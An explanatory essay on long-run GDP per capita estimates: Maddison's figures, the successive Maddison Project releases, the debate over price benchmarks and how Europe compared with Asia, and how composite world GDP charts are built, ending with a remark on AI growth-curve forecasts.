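| England (Great Britain from 1700) | 919 | 1,205 | 1,134 | 1,167 | 1,540 | 2,200 |
| Holland | 876 | 1,195 | 1,454 | 2,662 | 2,105 | 2,609 |
| Northern Italy | 1,486 | 1,716 | 1,503 | 1,336 | 1,447 | 1,336 |
| Spain | 907 | 819 | 846 | 892 | 814 | 916 |

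England and Holland more than doubled their incomes between 1348 and 1800, while Spain ended where it began and northern Italy became poorer. Allen found a similar split in wages, which stayed fairly high around the North Sea after the Black Death but fell towards subsistence in Germany, Italy and Spain.

Maddison put western European income at 771 dollars in 1500 and 1,204 in 1820. Bolt and van Zanden concluded that it was perhaps 1,200 or more in 1500 and nearly 1,400 in 1820. Estimated growth between the two dates therefore falls from 0.14% a year to about 0.05%, which is no faster than Maddison's average for the whole world.

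The figure for 1500 is still rough. It is an unweighted average of six countries, so Holland counts as much as the much larger Spain. The new research behind the release included no series for France, which had about a quarter of western Europe's people. Leonardo Ridolfi has since filled that gap, and Broadberry reports that his results fit the wider pattern of no lasting growth outside the north-west.

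A higher income in 1500 also implies faster growth between 1000 and 1500, as Emanuele Felice noted in the 2014 article that Equitable Growth excerpted. That follows only if Maddison's figure of 427 dollars for the year 1000 is right, and it may also be too low. An estimate based on the Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England in 1086, is 723 dollars.

The annual series show that growth was far from steady. English income per person rose by 0.76% a year in the half-century after the Black Death, when population fell faster than output. It then changed little until about 1650, and rose by 0.82% a year in the following half-century. Italy and Spain also had periods of growth, but later lost the gains. Broadberry argues that north-western Europe rose mainly because it avoided such reversals.

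### Europe and Asia around 1800

In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued that western Europeans were still no richer in the late 1700s than the average person in China, Japan or some areas of southeast Asia, and were possibly poorer. In other passages he limited the claim to the richest regions, such as the lower Yangzi in China. Paul Bairoch had earlier put China roughly level with western Europe in 1800, and Hanley had made a similar claim for Japan. Maddison put western Europe at twice the Chinese level in 1820.

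Maddison objected that Pomeranz relied on partial evidence and never estimated total output. Besides the difference in urban shares, he pointed out that western Europe had a smaller share of its workers in farming and that its people ate more meat and dairy. He also found that Pomeranz had mistakenly compared Chinese life expectancy at age one, which was 32 years, with English life expectancy at birth. Because 17% of English infants died before their first birthday, English life expectancy at age one was about seven years higher than at birth.

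Maddison made his own rough estimate for the lower Yangzi. In 1753 the region paid 45% more land tax per person than China as a whole. If income differed by the same proportion, the region's income was about 870 dollars per person, compared with 1,080 in western Europe and more than 1,400 in the United Kingdom. Tax is a crude proxy for income, but the estimate does compare a rich region with a rich country.

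Better evidence came from Li Bozhong's reconstruction of output in one district of the Yangzi delta in the 1820s. Li and van Zanden found that income there was 40 to 50% below the Dutch level. On this basis, Bolt and van Zanden kept Maddison's figure of 600 dollars for China in 1820. Tirthankar Roy also found that incomes in Bengal in 1763 were much lower than in England. Bolt and van Zanden concluded that research had generally disproved the charge that Maddison underestimated Asian incomes in this period.

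Van Zanden estimated that Java's GDP per capita in the 1820s was about a third of the Dutch level, similar to Maddison's estimate. But the gap was smaller when he compared living standards directly, using wages, food, life expectancy and height.

Maddison was less accurate about how incomes changed in earlier centuries. He kept China's GDP per person at 600 dollars from 1300 to 1820 and India's at about 550 from 1500. The 2013 release has India at 793 dollars in 1600, falling to 648 by 1800. Broadberry and his colleagues later put China at about 1,000 dollars around the year 1000, more than twice Maddison's 450. In their series, China stayed relatively rich under the Ming dynasty, then income fell under the Qing while population grew rapidly. By the 1820s, China's income per person was about 40% lower than eight centuries earlier, which partly explains why Western Europe pulled ahead.

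Broadberry dates the gap between the leading regions of Europe and China to after 1700. That date depends on his assumption that income in the Yangzi delta exceeded the Chinese average by about 75% in every earlier period, as it did in the 1820s. A Chinese average of 1,000 dollars therefore gives the delta 1,750. The 45% margin in Maddison's tax evidence for 1753 would give it only 1,450, and the gap would open earlier. The choice of European region also matters, because income in the province of Holland alone was already 2,662 dollars in 1600.

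The two sides are now much closer than they were in 2000. Pomeranz has accepted that he exaggerated, and he also dates the divergence to the eighteenth century. For Japan, later research is slightly closer to Hanley's position. Kyoji Fukao and colleagues argue that Maddison overstated Japanese growth in the late nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth. That implies a higher income in the 1860s than Maddison estimated, though still far below the English level that Hanley claimed.

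## The 2018, 2020 and 2023 releases, and what a world GDP chart now contains

Maddison put Australia's income per person in 1820 at 41% of the US level. Leandro Prados de la Escosura, in *International Comparisons of Real Product, 1820–1990* (2000), put it at 102%. Part of the gap arises because they counted different people, but they also disagreed about which year's prices to use. Maddison valued output in every period at 1990 prices, while Prados wanted to compare countries at the prices of the time. Maddison's successors moved towards Prados's position in their 2018 release and mostly moved back in 2020.

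### The dispute over 1990 prices

Comparing countries at past prices requires PPPs for the past, and economists have constructed few for years before 1960 because the work is slow and expensive. Prados instead inferred them from the relationship between price levels and other data for 1950 to 1990, when direct PPPs exist. He estimated how a country's price level depended on its income at the market exchange rate and on features such as openness to trade, size and inflows of foreign capital, then applied the same relationship to earlier years.

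His results go back to 1820 for six countries. The table compares them with Maddison's, with US income per person as 100.

| | Maddison, 1820 | Prados, 1820 | Maddison, 1900 | Prados, 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 41 | 102 | 98 | 98 |
| United Kingdom | 136 | 97 | 110 | 92 |
| Netherlands | 146 | 80 | 84 | 72 |
| France | 90 | 71 | 70 | 77 |
| Denmark | 101 | 51 | 74 | 67 |

Maddison replied in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* that his Australian figure includes Aboriginal people, while Prados counted only white settlers. Maddison's figure of 518 and Prados's of 1,285, both in 1990 dollars, may not conflict. If Aboriginal people lived at Maddison's floor of 400 dollars and settlers at Prados's level, Maddison's average implies that settlers were about 13% of the population.

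That reply does not cover the European countries, where the gaps are also large. For these, Maddison objected that Prados had assumed a relationship from 1950–1990 also held in 1820, and that his method needed estimates of GDP in the money of the time, which often don't exist. Even for the United States, Prados had to create them by multiplying estimates of real output for 1820–1860 by price indices. Maddison called the results "too shaky" to challenge his own for 1820. That seems fair, but Prados covers 23 countries by 1880, and the data he needed are better for the later years.

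Prados's criticism of Maddison's method also holds without his own estimates. He projected incomes from one modern benchmark to the date of another, using the same growth series throughout, and compared the results with the second benchmark. A direct comparison for 1950 put Dutch income at 51% of the US level. Projecting back from 1990 gives 66%, which is 29% too high, even though the projection covers only forty years and the Netherlands has good statistics.

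One reason for such errors is that national growth figures use each country's own prices and its own mix of products. A PPP should reflect what people buy in both countries. When a researcher projects income back by a year, the calculation also changes the PPP, in line with the difference in inflation:

PPP(t−1) = PPP(t) × (1 + US inflation) / (1 + the country's inflation)

Suppose every product costs the same number of pesos in one country as it costs dollars in the United States, so the true PPP is 1. The price of cloth then halves in both countries and nothing else changes. Americans had spent half their money on cloth, so their price index falls by 25%. People in the other country had spent a tenth, so theirs falls by 5%. The PPP is still 1, but using these indexes to project it back from the later year gives 0.75/0.95, or 0.79, for the earlier one. That overstates the other country's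 earlier income by 27%, even though every price was measured correctly.

The other reason is that errors in the growth rates add up as the projection goes further back. Bolt, Inklaar and colleagues (2018), in *Rebasing 'Maddison'*, note that such errors are most likely during wars and periods of high inflation, and in countries with weak statistical offices.

Maddison accepted that spending patterns had changed radically. He thought some of the changes might have affected all countries similarly, but that this needed investigation. When modern benchmarks did not match growth rates, he blamed the benchmarks.

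### Two series in the 2018 release

For the 2018 release, Bolt and colleagues replaced the single benchmark with multiple benchmarks. They collected 68 income comparisons for years before 1950, covering 36 of the 77 countries with income estimates that far back. For years after 1950, they used successive rounds of modern price collection. They interpolated between benchmarks and used growth rates to project back from the first one. Africa had almost no historical benchmarks, so they inferred 1950 income levels for many African countries from wages and the urban share of the population.

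This approach gives each country a level of income and a growth rate that do not match, so Bolt and colleagues published two series, labelled CGDPpc and RGDPNApc in the data file. CGDPpc is for comparing income levels between countries in a given year. RGDPNApc starts from the 2011 benchmark and follows each country's own growth figures, so it is for measuring growth. The two are equal in 2011 and can differ greatly before that.

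Switzerland is the most extreme case. Its income per person in 1872 was 67% of the US level in the first series and more than 150% in the second. The second figure is hard to believe because the growth series implies that Swiss prices in 1872, 1910 and 1929 were only 28 to 31% of US prices. In 2011, prices were that low in countries such as Bangladesh and Yemen, whose income at market exchange rates was less than 5% of the US level. Switzerland's was between 49 and 67% in the three earlier years. The historical benchmarks give Swiss prices of 71 to 98% of the US level, which is much more normal for a country that rich. Ward and Devereux's *New Income Comparisons for the late Nineteenth and Early Twentieth Century* reports a similar conflict for 1910, when projection makes Switzerland the world's richest economy.

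For Britain in 1870, the levels series gives 3,846 in 2011 dollars and the growth series gives 5,716. The US figure is 3,736 in both, so Britain was 3% richer by the first series and 53% richer by the second. A user who wrongly calculated growth from the levels series would find that British income rose by 1.6% a year from 1870 to 2011, compared with 1.3% in the growth series.

Bolt and colleagues offered two kinds of evidence that the levels series is better for comparing countries. Prices tend to be higher in richer countries, and the price levels implied by the historical benchmarks fit the modern version of this pattern more closely than those implied by projection. They also tested how well each series predicts growth, since poorer countries tend to catch up with richer ones that are otherwise similar. Both series gave a catch-up rate of about 2% a year, but the standard error was 15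 to 20% smaller with the levels series. They acknowledged that this second result is useful only to readers who already believe that poorer countries catch up in this way.

An attraction of the new method was that only new historical research, not a new round of modern price collection, could change the figures for 1870. But it required many judgements about which benchmarks to exclude and which series to cut short, and it produced some implausibly low incomes. Brazil's was 686 dollars in 1910, just below the 700 that Bolt and colleagues treated as subsistence. Fourteen other countries, including Mexico, Peru and Chile, also fell below that line.

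### Why the 2020 release returned to 1990 prices

Bolt and van Zanden wrote on the release page, *Maddison Project Database 2020* (2020), that applying the 2018 approach systematically gave results that conflicted with what economic historians knew. For the new release, they had first planned to replace Maddison's 1990 benchmark with the 2011 one, which had better price data. Van Zanden recalled in *In Maddison's footsteps* (2020) that the switch made Iraq the richest country in the world in 1914.

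The rising price of oil explains the Iraqi result. A country that pumps the same number of barrels every year has no growth in volume, but it becomes richer if oil becomes more expensive relative to other goods. Iraq's income was therefore high in 2011, when oil prices peaked, but its growth series leaves out the gains from higher prices, so projecting back with that series makes the country look rich long before the oil boom. In Peru, by contrast, export prices probably fell relative to those of other goods, so income rose less than output, and projecting back put the country below subsistence for long periods.

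Bolt and van Zanden then tested three methods of setting income levels. The first used the 1990 benchmark, and the second used the 2011 benchmark. The third used several modern benchmarks back to 1950 and projected further back from there. For each method, they calculated income ratios between countries before 1940 and compared them with independent estimates. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 if the calculated ratios account for all the variation in the independent ones and 0 if they account for none. They also counted how often each method put a country below subsistence, which they set at $400 in 1990 prices and $694 in 2011 prices.

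| Price benchmark | Fit with independent estimates (R²) | Figures below subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.65 | 184 (1.0%) |
| 2011 | about 0.57 | 312 (1.8%) |
| Several since 1950 | about 0.57 | 386 (2.6%) |

The 1990 benchmark did best on both counts. Bolt and van Zanden suggested that it was a good compromise, because later benchmarks use better price data but are further from the past, while earlier ones are closer to it but use cruder data. In another check, against Prados's estimates, the 1990 benchmark and the several benchmarks did about equally well, and the 2011 benchmark did worse.

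The result gives only limited support for using 1990 prices. The difference in fit is modest, and even the best version leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. The subsistence counts are also not quite comparable. US prices rose by 59% between 1990 and 2011, so the threshold of 400 dollars in 1990 prices equals 636 dollars in 2011 prices, and the 2011 threshold of 694 dollars is stricter. More importantly, the third method is only part of the one used in the 2018 release, which also used historical benchmarks from before 1950. The test could not fairly include those benchmarks, since a series adjusted to fit them would match them automatically. The test therefore shows that 1990 is the best of the three modern starting points, but not that projecting from it is better than using good historical evidence.

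Bolt and van Zanden did keep some of that evidence. They adjusted a country's pre-1940 series where a good historical benchmark differed from the projection by more than 10%. Most benchmarks differed by less, so they made few changes.

For recent decades they also used 2011 prices, because these better reflect how rich countries are today. To connect the two benchmarks, they added a constant correction to each country's annual growth rate from 1990 to 2011. For China, where 2011 prices lower income by 23%, the correction works out to about 1.2 percentage points a year. The database's growth rates for these two decades therefore differ from those in national statistics, whose growth rates Maddison had always tried to preserve.

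The 2020 release reports incomes in 2011 dollars, but its historical comparisons between countries still use mainly 1990 prices. Dividing by 1.59 makes the figures roughly comparable with Maddison's, which are in 1990 dollars. Western Europe's income in 1820 is 2,307 in 2011 dollars, or about 1,450 in 1990 dollars, a fifth higher than Maddison's estimate. The world average for that year is 1,174, or about 740 after conversion, compared with his 667.

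### The 2023 release and the US–British comparison

The 2023 release kept this method. *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) lists a comparison of the United States and Britain around 1909 as one of the two main changes to Maddison's approach. Maddison estimated that British income was 10% above US income in 1900 and that the United States overtook Britain soon afterwards. Pieter Woltjer's direct comparison for 1907–1909 instead puts US income 26% above Britain's. Projecting back from that figure makes the two countries equal in 1880.

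To fit this benchmark, Bolt and van Zanden had to change the growth of one of the two countries after 1908. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* chart, they changed the British series for 1908–1950 because they doubted the price indices used to remove inflation from it. Britain had two waves of inflation in the world wars, along with large swings in relative prices and exchange rates. Bolt and van Zanden had earlier described the same correction as a change to the US series, for almost the same reasons. In both accounts they leave the question of whether they chose correctly to future research.

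The benchmark moves the date of the American lead, while the choice between the two series affects which country's history changes. Ward and Devereux had argued for an even earlier date, in the 1870s, which Broadberry had disputed. In the 2020 figures, which already include Woltjer's benchmark, Britain was 21% richer than the United States in 1870, between the 3% and 53% of the 2018 release. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson found that Americans were probably already richer than the British in the eighteenth century. They counted only the settler colonies and left out indigenous people, as Prados did for Australia.

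The 2023 release covers 169 countries and runs to 2022, according to Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2024). It has almost 2,800 figures for years before 1820, compared with 158 in Maddison's dataset. Much of the increase comes from annual estimates where earlier releases gave one figure per half-century. Many of these estimates rely on wages and the share of people living in cities, so hundreds of annual figures for one country may all depend on the same few assumptions. Tax records allow a more direct estimate in only a few early cases, such as England in 1086, Tuscany in 1427 and Holland in 1514. Some series also cover different territory over time. The figures for Britain cover only England before 1700, and those for the Netherlands cover only Holland before 1807.

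Guthmann's *On the measurement of growth over the long run* offers competing estimates for 1820 to 2020. He compares countries with Britain instead of the United States and concludes that the Maddison Project overestimates growth. If he is right, people in the past were richer than the database suggests.

The 2023 release still appears to be the latest. Our World in Data used it when updating its chart of world GDP in July 2026, and doesn't expect to update its chart of GDP per capita until April 2027.

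### A world GDP chart today

A reader who looks up world GDP since the year 1 will probably find a line that combines several datasets. The notes to Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* explain how its staff put theirs together:

| Years | Source | How they used it |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 to 2025 | World Bank | Levels of GDP, in 2021 international dollars |
| 1820 to 1990 | Maddison Project Database 2023 | Growth rates, applied backwards from the World Bank's 1990 figure |
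| 1 to 1820 | Maddison's own database, final version of 2010 | Growth rates, applied backwards from the resulting 1820 figure |

The staff join the sources this way because each uses different prices. The World Bank's figures start in 1990, and the Maddison Project's regional estimates start in 1820.

None of the new research on incomes before 1820 therefore affects the growth the chart shows between year 1 and 1820. The 2023 release includes the higher estimates for Roman provinces, medieval England and Song China, but only as figures for individual countries. The world line still uses Maddison's figures for a few reference years, in which he assumed the incomes of most of the world's people. By his figures in *Contours*, world output grew about 6.6-fold over that period.

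The joins also change the early levels without new evidence about them. Maddison's world income per person in year 1 was 70% of his 1820 figure. If we apply that ratio to the higher 1820 average in the 2020 release, income per person in year 1 rises from 467 to about 517 in 1990 dollars. A new round of World Bank prices can shift the whole line again, including the Roman Empire period.

These weaknesses matter for some AI forecasts that rely on curves in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. David Roodman fitted such a curve to long-run data in 2020, and Ben Garfinkel objected in the same year that the early data cannot support it. Bradford DeLong's 1998 series goes back a million years, and What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes it as combining Michael Kremer's population figures with Maddison's incomes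 for the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. DeLong inferred earlier incomes from population. According to Equitable Growth, he based this on the period from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, when each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with 1,165 dollars more income per person. Fitting a curve to his series is therefore partly circular, because the curve will partly reproduce that assumption. Maddison did not use this formula, but his early figures give only limited support to such curves. In *Contours*, world output grows by 0.01% a year in the first millennium, 0.15% from 1000 to 1500 and 0.32% from 1500 to 1820, and faster population growth accounts for about four fifths of the acceleration. Even the population figures are uncertain enough to change the shape of the curve. With Durand's 297 million people in year 1, instead of Maddison's 226 million,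 the world's population would have fallen over the next thousand years.
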